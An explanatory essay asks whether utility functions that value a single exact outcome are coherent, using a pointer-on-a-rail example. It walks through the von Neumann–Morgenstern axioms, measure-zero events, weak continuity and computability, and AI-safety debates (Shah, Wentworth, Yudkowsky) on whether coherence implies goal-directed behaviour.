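# Are utility functions that reward a single or extremely concentrated outcome coherent?

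## What a single-outcome goal is and what coherence asks of it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent (anything that makes choices) assigns a number to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. The theory puts almost no limits on these numbers, so an agent can have a single-outcome goal, which places all the value on one exact outcome and none on any other. Such goals raise difficulties that ordinary goals do not, mainly because the one outcome that counts may never occur.

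Suppose an agent wants a pointer to stop at an exact point, x\*, 40 centimetres from the left end of a metre-long rail. Even a stop at 40.0001 centimetres is a failure. The agent can spin the pointer with a motor, push it by hand or slide it against a peg, and it cares only whether the pointer ends at x\*.

A goal alone does not determine what an agent should do. In the university lecture notes *Utility Theory*, for example, an agent has the goal of coffee, but coffee may be unavailable or may take a thirty-minute wait. The pointer agent has the same problem if no available motor is sure to reach x\*. It needs a way to compare imperfect options, and decision theorists do this using preferences over everything the agent might choose.

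### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a test from the philosopher James M. Joyce. A description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer the outcome with some further circumstance present to the same outcome without it. If an agent cared how long the pointer took, the outcome would have to include the time. This agent doesn't care, so the pointer's position is enough. For an agent that treats every miss alike, "hit" and "miss" would be enough, but it helps to keep track of positions because they are what the motors produce.

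A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and each option open to the agent yields one. The textbook chapter *Preferences under uncertainty* gives the example of a raffle ticket that yields a car with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise. Similarly, a worn motor that stops the pointer at x\* with probability 3/4 and otherwise lets it run to the left end gives a lottery over those two positions. Some textbooks allow only lotteries with a finite list of outcomes, as does the chapter *Preferences and Utility* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. A pointer that can stop anywhere on the rail needs a wider definition that also allows probability to be spread continuously along a line.

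A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella in hand is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unburdened 10. Taking the umbrella then has expected utility 5, and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the three numbers are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now the better option. So the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The changes that never affect any choice are multiplying all the utilities by one positive number and adding a constant to all of them.

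In the pointer example, an agent with an all-or-nothing utility function assigns 1 to x\* and 0 to every other position, so the expected utility of an option is the probability that the pointer stops exactly at x\*. The worn motor's expected utility is 3/4. Any other pair of numbers with the higher one assigned to x\*, such as 500 and 20, would lead to the same choices, because multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant turns one pair into the other. So there is no fact about how badly this agent wants x\*. Strength of desire shows up only in trade-offs, and this agent has nothing to trade off except chances of success, because it considers all the other outcomes equally worthless.

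### Probability zero, density and atoms

The worn motor was an easy case because it had a real chance of stopping at x\*. A motor that spins the pointer evenly is equally likely to stop it in any two stretches of the same length. A one-millimetre stretch around x\* then has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a stretch a thousand times shorter has a chance of 1 in a million. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, makes the same argument about a dart hitting the central line of a dartboard. A strip 1/n as wide as the board has probability 1/n, and the line lies inside every such strip, so its probability is below 1/n for every n. Zero is the only non-negative real number that small.

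Yet the pointer could stop at x\*, since it has to stop somewhere and nothing distinguishes that point from its neighbours. Wherever it stops, that point had probability zero beforehand. Parker writes in *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* that such events "occur all the time". We can't avoid this by giving every point the same positive probability, because however small it was, the probabilities of some finite number of points would add up to more than 1. An outcome or set of outcomes has measure zero under a given distribution when its probability is zero, which does not make it impossible.

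Some philosophers, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, disagree because they hold that only the impossible should have probability zero. They would give a point like x\* an infinitesimal probability, larger than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Parker argues against this in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, using a spinner on a circle. Mark a point on the circle, then another one radian further round, and continue without end. A full turn is 2π radians, so no two marks coincide. Let C be the set of all the marks and let D be the same set without the first mark. Turning C by one radian gives exactly D, so if the spinner favours no direction, C and D must have the same probability. But the probability of C is the probability of D plus that of the first mark. The first mark therefore has probability exactly zero, and the subtraction works as well with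 infinitesimals as with ordinary numbers. A defender of infinitesimals can still deny that a perfectly even spinner is possible, but that seems hard to accept. Giving each point probability zero is the better default for the pointer.

Two points that both have probability zero can still differ in density, which is the probability per unit of length close to a point. The even spin has a density of 1 per metre all along the rail. A better motor might stop the pointer near x\* more often, giving a density of 50 per metre there. The chance of stopping in a one-millimetre stretch around x\* would then be about 50 × 0.001, or 5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the even spin. The chance of stopping exactly at x\* is zero with either motor. A density can exceed 1 because it is not itself a probability.

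An atom is a single outcome with positive probability. If a latch on the rail catches the pointer at x\* one time in five, and otherwise the pointer is equally likely to stop anywhere, then x\* becomes an atom with probability 0.2. The all-or-nothing agent values this device at 0.2.

The latch shows why "measure zero" is relative to a distribution. Under the even spin x\* has measure zero, but with the latch it has positive probability, and if the agent slides the pointer against a peg fixed at x\*, the probability of a hit is 1. A motor that moves in whole centimetres, with equal chances of stopping at each of the 101 marks from 0 to 100, hits x\* about once in a hundred tries. (If the target were 40.05 centimetres, that motor could never reach it, and "impossible" would be the right word.) Mathematicians also say a point has measure zero simply because it has no length. That is true whatever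 the agent does, so it can't be used to judge the agent's chances of hitting the point.

There is no neutral kind of randomness either, because, as Parker points out, a "uniform" distribution presupposes a choice of coordinates or of some background measure. Anyone who calls a target hopelessly small is therefore assuming some random process and needs to specify it. Under the even spin, the chance of stopping within one centimetre of x\* is 2 per cent. If a machine instead draws a number evenly between 0 and 1 and places the pointer at its square root, the chance is 0.41² − 0.39², or 1.6 per cent.

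### Four forms of the goal

People write the goal "exactly x\* and nothing else" in at least four ways. In the table, the tolerance ε is the distance from x\* within which a stop still counts as a hit.

| Form | Utility at x\* | Utility elsewhere | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | Only an exact hit has value |
| (b) Tolerance | 1 | 1 within ε of x\*, 0 beyond | Near misses count as hits |
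| (c) Dirac delta | No ordinary number | 0 | The value is a spike of total area 1, which is a measure and not a utility function |
| (d) Infinite or enormous value | Infinite, or far above everything else | Ordinary values, which may differ from each other | Other outcomes still matter to the agent, though much less than x\* |

People confuse the four forms partly because they look the same on a graph, a flat line with a spike at x\*, and partly because forms (a) and (c) are both limits of form (b) as the tolerance ε shrinks. If the peak's height stays at 1, the limit is form (a). If the height is 1/(2ε), so that the area under the peak is always 1, the limit is the Dirac delta of form (c). The height is then 50 per metre at a tolerance of one centimetre and 5,000 per metre at a tenth of a millimetre. At any fixed tolerance, the two peaks describe the same preferences, since one is a multiple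 of the other. They differ only in the limit, where form (a) depends on the probability of hitting x\* exactly and form (c) depends on the probability density at x\*.

Form (d) is easy to mistake for a stronger version of form (a). If a hit is worth a trillion and every miss is worth exactly 0, the agent makes the same choices as one that values a hit at 1. A large finite value changes the agent's choices only when it also cares about other things, such as the electricity the motor uses. An infinite value is a different case, because the usual definition of a utility function allows only real numbers, and infinity is not one.

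### What "coherent" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats its subject as the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and preferences "cohere together". Thoma describes a common reading of expected utility theory, on which it is an account of what it is to have coherent ends. Even on that reading, the theory excludes certain combinations of preferences but does not prescribe the content of the ends. The pointer agent's goal is therefore not incoherent merely because it is narrow or odd. Showing that some ends are irrational in themselves would require a further theory.

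Even with oddness set aside, a person who asks whether a single-outcome goal is coherent could be asking about three separate things.

Do the preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility? This is the formal question, and one can answer it without knowing anything about motors.

Coherence requires the agent's preferences to rank every option it may face. If an agent assigns infinite utility to an outcome, two of its options may have no well-defined comparison. An all-or-nothing agent has a milder problem. Offered the even spin and the motor that crowds the pointer towards x\*, it computes zero expected utility for both and is indifferent. Indifference counts as a ranking, but it doesn't help the agent choose which motor to buy.

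An agent with a single-outcome goal may be unable to find a best option and carry it out. Thoma distinguishes using decision theory to judge whether an act was rational from using it to guide an agent to a rational act, and notes that a theory could do one well and the other badly. An agent might have impeccable preferences about x\* but no way to work out which action serves them. There may also be no best option. If the agent can build a latch that works with any probability below 1, but never with probability 1, then for every latch it could build, there is a better one.

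The answers can depend on the form of the goal. With a tolerance of one centimetre and a decent motor, the pointer agent should have little difficulty with any of the three questions. With the all-or-nothing form, it can satisfy the axioms and still be indifferent among most of its motors.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms in 1944. The axioms are conditions on preferences among lotteries and do not mention utility.

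An agent satisfies completeness if, for any two lotteries, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. The usual defence is that an agent has to act, and in choosing one option it treats that option as at least as good as the other. Many philosophers are unconvinced. To take the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, it is doubtful that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

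Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The standard argument for it is the money pump. If an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C, it will swap A for B with a trader, then B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It then has A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

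The third axiom is mixture continuity. If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q. Someone who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The axiom rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no risk of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people feel that they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

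Independence means that if A is at least as good as B, then a lottery with some chance of A and otherwise C is at least as good as one with the same chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C is. People break this rule in a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version there are a hundred tickets, and many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. When tickets 35 to 100 are changed to pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. In each case those tickets pay the same under both options, so by independence they should not affect the choice.

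Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the harmless changes of scale described above. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both the existence and the uniqueness of the function in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. However, the textbook theorem covers a finite set of outcomes, and the pointer can stop at infinitely many points.

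## Checking an all-or-nothing goal against the axioms of expected utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from preferences and produces a utility function. The pointer agent already has a utility function, so we can check its preferences against the axioms directly, without restricting the outcomes to a finite list. The expected utility of an option is the probability that the pointer stops exactly at x\*. Every lottery on the rail has such a probability, even one that spreads the pointer over infinitely many points, and the agent ranks lotteries by that probability alone. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms but violate weak continuity, a stronger condition that economists often add.

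### Ranking lotteries by the chance of a hit

Suppose three motors, P, Q and R, hit x\* with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, and it is indifferent between two motors that hit equally often, however they miss. Completeness holds because, given any two probabilities, either they are equal or one is larger. Transitivity holds because it holds for numbers, so the agent also prefers P to R.

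The other two axioms concern mixtures. A mixture's chance of a hit is the weighted average of the chances of its parts, so an agent that uses P with probability t and R otherwise has a hit chance of 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t). Mixture continuity requires some t at which this mixture is as good as Q. Q's hit chance is 0.5, so t = 1/2. For any hit chances p > q > r, the required t is (q − r)/(p − r), which always lies between 0 and 1.

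To check independence, we can mix P and Q each half and half with R. The first mixture achieves the goal with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, so the agent still prefers the mixture containing P. Mixing shrinks the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 but doesn't change its sign. The same holds for any other third lottery, because it adds the same amount to both probabilities.

This argument needs only a target that has a probability, so a goal with a tolerance passes in the same way. (An infinite value for x\* would not, because it breaks mixture continuity.)

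None of the axioms involves distance between outcomes. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, gives a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes drawn from any set, even an infinite one with no notion of which outcomes are near each other. An agent can therefore treat a stop at 40.0001 centimetres the same as a stop at the left end without violating any axiom. Spinu and Wakker (2012) derive expected utility for a wider class of lotteries, also without continuity constraints.

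The pointer agent also satisfies a stricter condition, Countable Independence, which extends the independence axiom to mixtures of infinitely many lotteries and is discussed in *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020). If every lottery in one such mixture has at least as high a hit chance as its counterpart in another, the first mixture has at least as high a hit chance as the second, so an all-or-nothing agent satisfies the condition. Russell and Isaacs argue that some agents with more ordinary-looking goals violate it, namely those whose preferences give rise to the St. Petersburg paradox. The St. Petersburg gamble is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected utility is infinite. No gamble can have infinite expected utility for an all-or-nothing agent, because no outcome is worth more than 1 to it.

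### The jump at x\*

Suppose a peg stops the pointer for certain at 40 + 1/n centimetres, which gives stops at 41, 40.5, 40.33 and so on. These stops approach x\*, but each has utility 0, while x\* itself has utility 1.

The jump affects choices between lotteries. Let B be a gamble that puts the pointer at x\* or at the left end, each with probability 1/2. The agent prefers a peg at exactly x\* to B, because the peg has expected utility 1 and B has 0.5. If someone moves the peg by a billionth of a centimetre, the agent prefers B. Small changes in probability don't reverse the preference in this way. The agent prefers a peg at x\* to B as long as the peg's chance of working is above 0.5.

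Weak continuity rules out this kind of reversal. A sequence of lotteries converges weakly to a lottery P if, for every bounded continuous function of the outcome, the function's average under the lotteries approaches its average under P. For example, the sure stops at 40 + 1/n converge weakly to the sure stop at 40, because a continuous function's value at 40 + 1/n approaches its value at 40 as n grows. Preferences are weakly continuous if, whenever two sequences converge weakly and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the first limit is at least as good as the second. The pointer agent violates this condition because it prefers B to every sure stop at 40 + 1/n but prefers the sure stop at 40 to B.

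Adding a tolerance moves the jump but does not remove it. With a tolerance of one centimetre, a stop at 41 centimetres counts as a hit and a stop at 41.0001 does not. Making utility fall gradually with distance removes the jump. *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) uses a suitable function in one of its proofs, max(1 − k·d, 0), where d is the distance from the target and k sets the steepness. With k at 100 per metre, a stop at x\* is worth 1, a stop half a centimetre away is worth 0.5, and a stop a centimetre or more away is worth 0. An agent with this utility function is weakly continuous, but the function gives some credit for near misses, unlike the original goal.

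### Which preferences are weakly continuous

Hosoya proves that complete and transitive preferences satisfy both independence and weak continuity exactly when a bounded, continuous utility function represents them. The economist Jean-Michel Grandmont proved a slightly narrower version in 1972 using functional analysis, but Hosoya's proof is more elementary.

If the utility function is bounded and continuous, then expected utilities converge whenever lotteries converge weakly, by the definition of weak convergence. So if every lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second.

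Conversely, suppose preferences satisfy independence and weak continuity. Weak continuity implies mixture continuity, so some utility function u represents the preferences. Suppose u has a peak at a point x, so that there are points arbitrarily close to x whose utility is lower than u(x) by at least some fixed amount. If we mix x with a small enough probability of one of these points, the utility of the mixture falls between theirs and u(x). The mixture is then better than all of these points but worse than x, their limit, which contradicts weak continuity. In the pointer example, B is a mixture of this kind. The same reasoning rules out sudden dips.

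The utility function must also be bounded. Suppose an agent's utility equals its money in dollars, and consider a gamble that pays 2 × 2ⁿ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is two dollars for every n, so the agent prefers it to one dollar for certain. But as n grows, the chance of winning anything shrinks towards zero, and the gambles converge weakly to getting nothing for certain, which the agent ranks below one dollar. All-or-nothing utility is bounded, so the pointer agent's only problem is the jump in its utility function.

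### Whether rationality requires weak continuity

Weak continuity requires a bounded utility function, which is a good reason to doubt that rationality requires weak continuity. Hosoya points out that the square root and the logarithm, two of the utility functions economists use most for money, are unbounded. Ok and Weaver add that an agent who always prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average can't have a bounded utility function if gains and losses have no limit. If weak continuity were a condition of rationality, much of standard economics would describe irrational people. Ok and Weaver classify transitivity and independence as rationality axioms and continuity as a regularity condition.

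However, one can reject weak continuity because it rules out logarithmic utility and still think something is wrong with the pointer agent's jump in utility at x\*. Hosoya proposes a weaker condition, sequential continuity, which requires weak continuity only within each of a series of growing regions that together cover all the outcomes. A logarithmic utility function meets this condition, but the pointer agent's does not, because some region must contain x\* along with the points around it. Ok and Weaver's replacement also allows unbounded utility, but it limits how fast utility can change with distance, and a jump exceeds any such limit.

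Kenneth Arrow defended continuity in 1966 as a "harmless simplification" that is almost inevitable in formalising real problems (quoted in Uyanik and Khan, 2021, *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*). As with crossing a road for a ten-dollar bill, Arrow argues that one cent with a small enough risk of death, perhaps one in ten billion, is better than nothing with no risk. The example changes a probability but not the outcomes, so it supports mixture continuity, which the pointer agent already satisfies.

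The two conditions are easy to confuse because they often coincide. Uyanik and Khan report that they are equivalent when independence holds and there are finitely many outcomes. In that case, a lottery can change only by moving probability from one outcome to another. With a continuous rail, the outcomes themselves can also shift slightly, and a defence of mixture continuity does not apply to that kind of change.

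Continuity may not be a harmless assumption either. Uyanik and Khan describe results, going back to Samuel Eilenberg in 1941, in which it has consequences for behaviour. One of these, by David Schmeidler, shows that if an agent has continuous and transitive preferences over a connected set of options, and strictly prefers at least one option to another, then its preferences must also be complete. Completeness is the axiom that philosophers doubt most, so anyone who adds continuity as a technicality may be assuming more than they intended.

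Whether the pointer agent's preferences are continuous also depends on what "close" means. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) compares several definitions of convergence. Under the strictest, lotteries converge only if the average of every function of the outcome converges, including functions with jumps. The stops at 40 + 1/n then do not converge to the stop at 40, because the all-or-nothing function has one value at 40 and another at every 40 + 1/n. The agent's preferences therefore count as continuous. Weak continuity instead defines closeness by distance along the rail, and an agent that cares only whether the pointer is at x\* has no obvious reason to accept that standard.

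A trader can't exploit the jump with a money pump either. The agent pays for a swap only if the swap raises its chance of a hit, and no series of such swaps can lead back to the lottery it started with. Weak continuity seems useful but not necessary for coherence. The drawbacks of lacking it are mostly practical, starting with measurement.

### Jumps and limited precision

An agent that can read the pointer's position to only finitely many decimal places can confirm a miss but never an exact hit. A reading of 40.000000 is compatible with x\* and with infinitely many points that are worth nothing. A reading error of a tenth of a millimetre changes the utility by at most 0.01 under the sloped utility function above, whereas under the all-or-nothing function an error, however small, can change it from 1 to 0.

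Constructive mathematics builds this kind of limit into its logic. A proof cannot assume that every statement is either true or false, so it cannot assume that the pointer either is or is not at x\*. *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* (Prasad, 2023) rebuilds expected utility on this basis, equating the truth of a statement with the conditions under which someone could verify it. An agent that can only learn that a number lies in some interval, however small, can never verify that the number equals 1.

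In Prasad's constructive approach, being unable to compare two lotteries is different from being indifferent between them. In one example, one prize is better if somebody proves a mathematical conjecture and the other is better if somebody refutes it, so the agent can't rank them until then. Its preferences satisfy constructive versions of the usual axioms, but no continuous utility function represents them, so the classical theorem fails. Prasad restores a version of the theorem by assuming that the agent can always either confirm that it is indifferent among all lotteries or find two that it ranks strictly. Assuming instead that every statement is true or false restores the classical result.

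In another of Prasad's examples, the ranking of two prizes flips as a quantity x passes 1. The usual recipe gives the better prize utility 1 and the worse prize utility 0, so the utility function jumps at that point. Giving one prize utility x and the other utility 1 avoids the jump and still flips the ranking in the right place, although utility is then no longer unique in the usual sense. Prasad works with finitely many prizes and lets the agent's information vary, so the comparison with the rail is only an analogy. But the pointer agent's jump can't be removed in a similar way, because every utility function that represents its preferences takes one value at x\* and a single lower value everywhere else.

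The same issue arises for computation. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (AI Alignment Forum, 2020), Abram Demski argues against requiring an agent to be able to compute the utility of a completely specified world. A computation reads only finitely many digits of the world's description before it stops, so a computable utility function can't depend too heavily on the rest. Demski's example is an agent that gets 10 if it pushes a button on some day and −10 if it never does. Up to scale, this is an all-or-nothing goal whose target is the set of histories in which the agent pushes the button. A program that searches the history for a push will run forever if there isn't one.

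Demski replies that the agent doesn't need to evaluate whole histories. It can assign a probability to a push on each future day and to no push at all, and revise these probabilities as the days pass. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* relies on the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a version of decision theory that assigns value directly to events instead of deriving it from complete worlds. Similarly, an agent that knows how often a latch catches the pointer at x\* can value the latch, even though it could never confirm a catch by measurement.

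Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the post later, was not convinced that this works in general. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. Simulating each day is easy, but the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts. No program can compute this number, which is known as Chaitin's constant. So whether an agent can compute its expected utility for a goal with a jump depends on its beliefs about the world. Kosoy's example is contrived, and the pointer's motors need not resemble it, but it shows that computable beliefs are not always enough.

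### Whether a best option exists

In an earlier comment replying to Demski, Kosoy had raised a different problem, which is that an optimal policy might not exist if the utility function is discontinuous. She also found such functions "strange and poorly motivated". Demski replied that he wanted to allow all coherent preferences, so as not to exclude any that humans might have. He suggested that an agent without an optimal policy could aim to keep its losses within a bound, though he had not worked this out.

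Kosoy is right about discontinuous utility functions in general, but for a single exact outcome the jump goes in a harmless direction. A target is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. A single point is closed, and so is the interval within one centimetre of x\*, endpoints included. A target is open if each of its points has some margin around it that also lies in the target. For example, the set of all positions strictly beyond x\* is open. Demski's button has an open target, because nothing that happens after the agent pushes the button can undo the success.

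For a closed target, the chance of a hit can jump up at a weak limit but can't jump down. This property is called upper semicontinuity, and it is part of the portmanteau theorem. The sloped functions give a quick proof. Suppose the lotteries P₁, P₂, P₃, … converge weakly to P.

1. The sloped function is 1 on the target and never negative, so the hit chance of each Pₙ is at most the function's average under Pₙ.
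2. As n grows, that average approaches the function's average under P, because the function is bounded and continuous.
3. As the slope becomes steeper, the average under P falls towards the hit chance of P itself. The hit chances along the sequence therefore can't settle at any level above P's.

A best option now exists whenever the set of available lotteries is compact, meaning that every sequence of them has a subsequence converging weakly to an available lottery. If a sequence of options has hit chances approaching the supremum, some subsequence converges to an available lottery, and by upper semicontinuity that lottery's hit chance is at least the supremum. For example, a motor with a dial that turns from 0 to 1, both ends included, gives a compact set if small turns of the dial change the lottery only slightly in the weak sense.

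The argument fails when the target is open. Suppose that at setting s the motor stops the pointer s centimetres beyond x\* with probability 1 − s, and otherwise at the left end. The agent wants the pointer strictly beyond x\*. It succeeds with probability 0.9 at a setting of 0.1 and 0.99 at 0.01, but at 0 the pointer stops exactly at x\*, which is a failure. Every setting above 0 is worse than some smaller positive one, so no setting is best. If stopping at x\* also counts as success, the target is closed and setting 0 succeeds for certain.

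Even with the open target, the agent loses little. It can choose a setting of 0.001 and give up at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the target, in line with Demski's suggestion about bounded losses. The same is true of every all-or-nothing goal, because the chance of hitting the target never exceeds 1 and some option always comes as close as the agent likes to the highest chance available.

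A closed target doesn't guarantee a best option if the set of options is missing its limit, as when the agent can build ever more reliable latches but never a perfect one. An agent with a continuous utility function would have the same trouble, because the problem lies in which latches are available. The guarantee can also be trivial. If none of the available motors gives x\* a positive probability, they are all equally good because they tie at zero.

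## Checking that the goal rules out some behaviour

The pointer agent satisfies the four axioms, but that may not mean much. If an agent can care about complete histories, meaning everything it observes and does from start to finish, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Someone with a single-outcome goal should therefore also check that some possible behaviour would be a mistake under that goal.

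### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a way to construct a utility function for any agent from its policy. At each step, the agent gets utility 1 if it takes the action its policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step by following its policy and would get less by following any other, so it is an expected utility maximiser. A version for complete histories assigns utility 1 to the history that results from the agent's behaviour and 0 to every other history.

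Each second, a motor on the rail can nudge the pointer left, nudge it right or leave it alone. Suppose it alternates between left and right for ten seconds. This is one of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of actions. If it has utility 1 and the rest have 0, as in the whole-history version, the motor has maximised its utility. We could define a utility function in the same way for a motor that always nudges left, or for one that never moves. Learning that a motor maximises some utility function over these histories therefore rules out none of the 59,049 sequences.

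The whole-history function is also an all-or-nothing utility function that rewards a single outcome. It has the same form as the pointer agent's utility function, except that its target is a history instead of a position.

When chance is involved, the target has to be the set of all histories in which the agent does what its policy prescribes, instead of a single history. This set has probability 1 under that policy. If the motor sometimes sticks, no single history is certain, and if the pointer's position varies continuously, every exact history may have probability zero.

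Shah's step-by-step scoring can go wrong if an action can end the process early. Suppose the third nudge burns out the motor, so an agent that makes it scores 1 for each of three steps and nothing afterwards. An agent that skipped that nudge would score 2 for the first two steps and 0 for the third, but could then score 7 more, for a total of 9. Giving credit only for whole histories avoids this, because an agent that departs even once scores nothing.

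The recipe works even for an agent caught in a money pump. If the agent's favourite history is the one in which it pays to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, it has lost nothing it cares about. On Joyce's test, the swaps belong in the description of the outcome only if the agent cares about them. But we can't tell whether it does from its behaviour alone.

Shah was answering an argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI system must maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* follows Shah in arguing that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour, so it doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

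### Writing the function down afterwards

Critics have called the result a Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole, and they object that it explains nothing. A utility function is normally useful because it summarises many choices. With 101 marks on the rail, there are 5,050 pairs of positions to choose between and infinitely many lotteries, but 101 numbers are enough to determine every choice. Nobody can write down the whole-history function without the full record of the behaviour, and nobody can use it to predict what happens in the eleventh second.

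Suppose the motor's battery will run flat after six seconds unless someone plugs it in. An agent that wanted ten seconds of twitching would plug it in if it could, but the motor just stops. The whole-history function now gives utility 1 to six seconds of twitching followed by four of stillness, so the motor's behaviour still counts as optimal. If we had set the goal as "ten seconds of twitching" at the start, we would have to conclude that the motor failed or that it never had the goal.

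"The pointer stops at x\*" is also an all-or-nothing goal, but we can use it to predict which of two latches an agent will buy before we have seen it buy one. So the all-or-nothing form is not what makes the whole-history function compatible with any behaviour.

### When only the final state has value

John Wentworth's *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) removes the freedom that Shah's recipe relies on by assigning value only to the state of the world at one final time. At each time step, the agent picks an action, which may depend on the time and the current state, and the state and action together determine the next state. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth excludes that case. Wentworth proves that some policies are not optimal under any other assignment of values.

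Suppose the pointer has three positions (the left end, x\* and the right end) and can move from any of them to any other in one step. Consider the policy of always staying put. If this policy is optimal, the left end must be worth at least as much as either of the other positions, because the agent could move to them from there but stays. The same reasoning applies at x\* and at the right end, so all three must be worth the same. An agent that follows this policy therefore can't be pursuing any goal about where the pointer ends up.

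Other policies do fit a goal. If the agent stays at either end but moves from x\* to the left end, the two ends must be equally good and x\* no better. A value of 1 for each end and 0 for x\* fits this policy, and an agent that wanted to be anywhere except x\* would have these values. A policy that goes to x\* from everywhere fits the pointer agent's goal.

The general proof works backwards from the final time. The value of a state S at an earlier time t is the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

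V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), taken over the states S′ reachable from S in one step.

An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value. If, at the same time step, the policy picks A over B from one state and B over A from another, then A and B must have equal value, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. If chains of these equalities link every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states are equally good. Otherwise, we can group the tied final states, rank the groups by the policy's choices and give them values in that order. The policy maximises these values.

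A final-state goal can also restrict behaviour well before the end. Suppose the pointer moves at most one centimetre per step and starts ten centimetres from x\*. With fifteen steps left, the agent can idle for five and still reach x\*. If it does, it must then move the pointer a full centimetre towards x\* on each of the remaining ten steps.

Wentworth notes that the result depends on having no earlier rewards. If they are allowed, any policy becomes optimal again, because the reward for each of its actions can be made large enough to outweigh everything that follows. He thinks coherence constrains behaviour when an agent is trying to affect things far in the future.

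The theorem involves no uncertainty, and the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in. In the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a critic objects that assuming values on outcomes already assumes most of what the theorem should prove, because coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive the values. Wentworth replies that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it were maximising a utility function over distant things.

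The critic also argues that a free enough choice of description can make any behaviour look like optimisation at a distance. This seems right, and it is easy to do in Wentworth's own setting. If the state includes a log of every action so far, only one route leads to each state, so the policy never faces the same pair of next states twice and can't choose inconsistently between them. Every policy is then optimal for some assignment of unequal final values, as in the whole-history version of Shah's recipe. A goal about the final state therefore rules out some behaviour only if that state doesn't record the whole history.

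### Waste by the agent's own standards

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) takes the agent's preferences as given and examines whether its choices waste something it wants. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better by the agent's own standards in at least one respect and worse in none.

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator named Robert has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives it saves. Suppose Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. He could save more people by buying the machine instead. If no such change in spending would save more lives, his choices must fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too large for the remaining budget. This is true even though Robert may never have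 thought of a price and doesn't value money in itself.

The pointer agent is in the same position with its battery. It values charge only as a way to get a hit, which is all it wants. Suppose ten units of charge would raise its chance of a hit by 0.3 if spent on the latch and by 0.1 if spent on the motor. If it has only ten units and spends them on the motor, its chance of a hit is 0.2 lower than it could have been.

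Under Shah's recipe, any spending by Robert could count as perfect, but only if we drop the assumption that he wants to save lives. Yudkowsky keeps that assumption, so he can find fault with Robert's choices. But because his argument assumes a goal about the world, it can't show that an agent has one. Shah accepts that the theorems describe how an agent with such goals should choose, and denies only that they show an intelligent system will have them.

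Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about how much this concedes. Whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, so pressure to become more coherent can change what it does. Yudkowsky has replied that training a system on later results would remove a preference for going round in circles. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how training shapes preferences, which the theorems alone don't establish.

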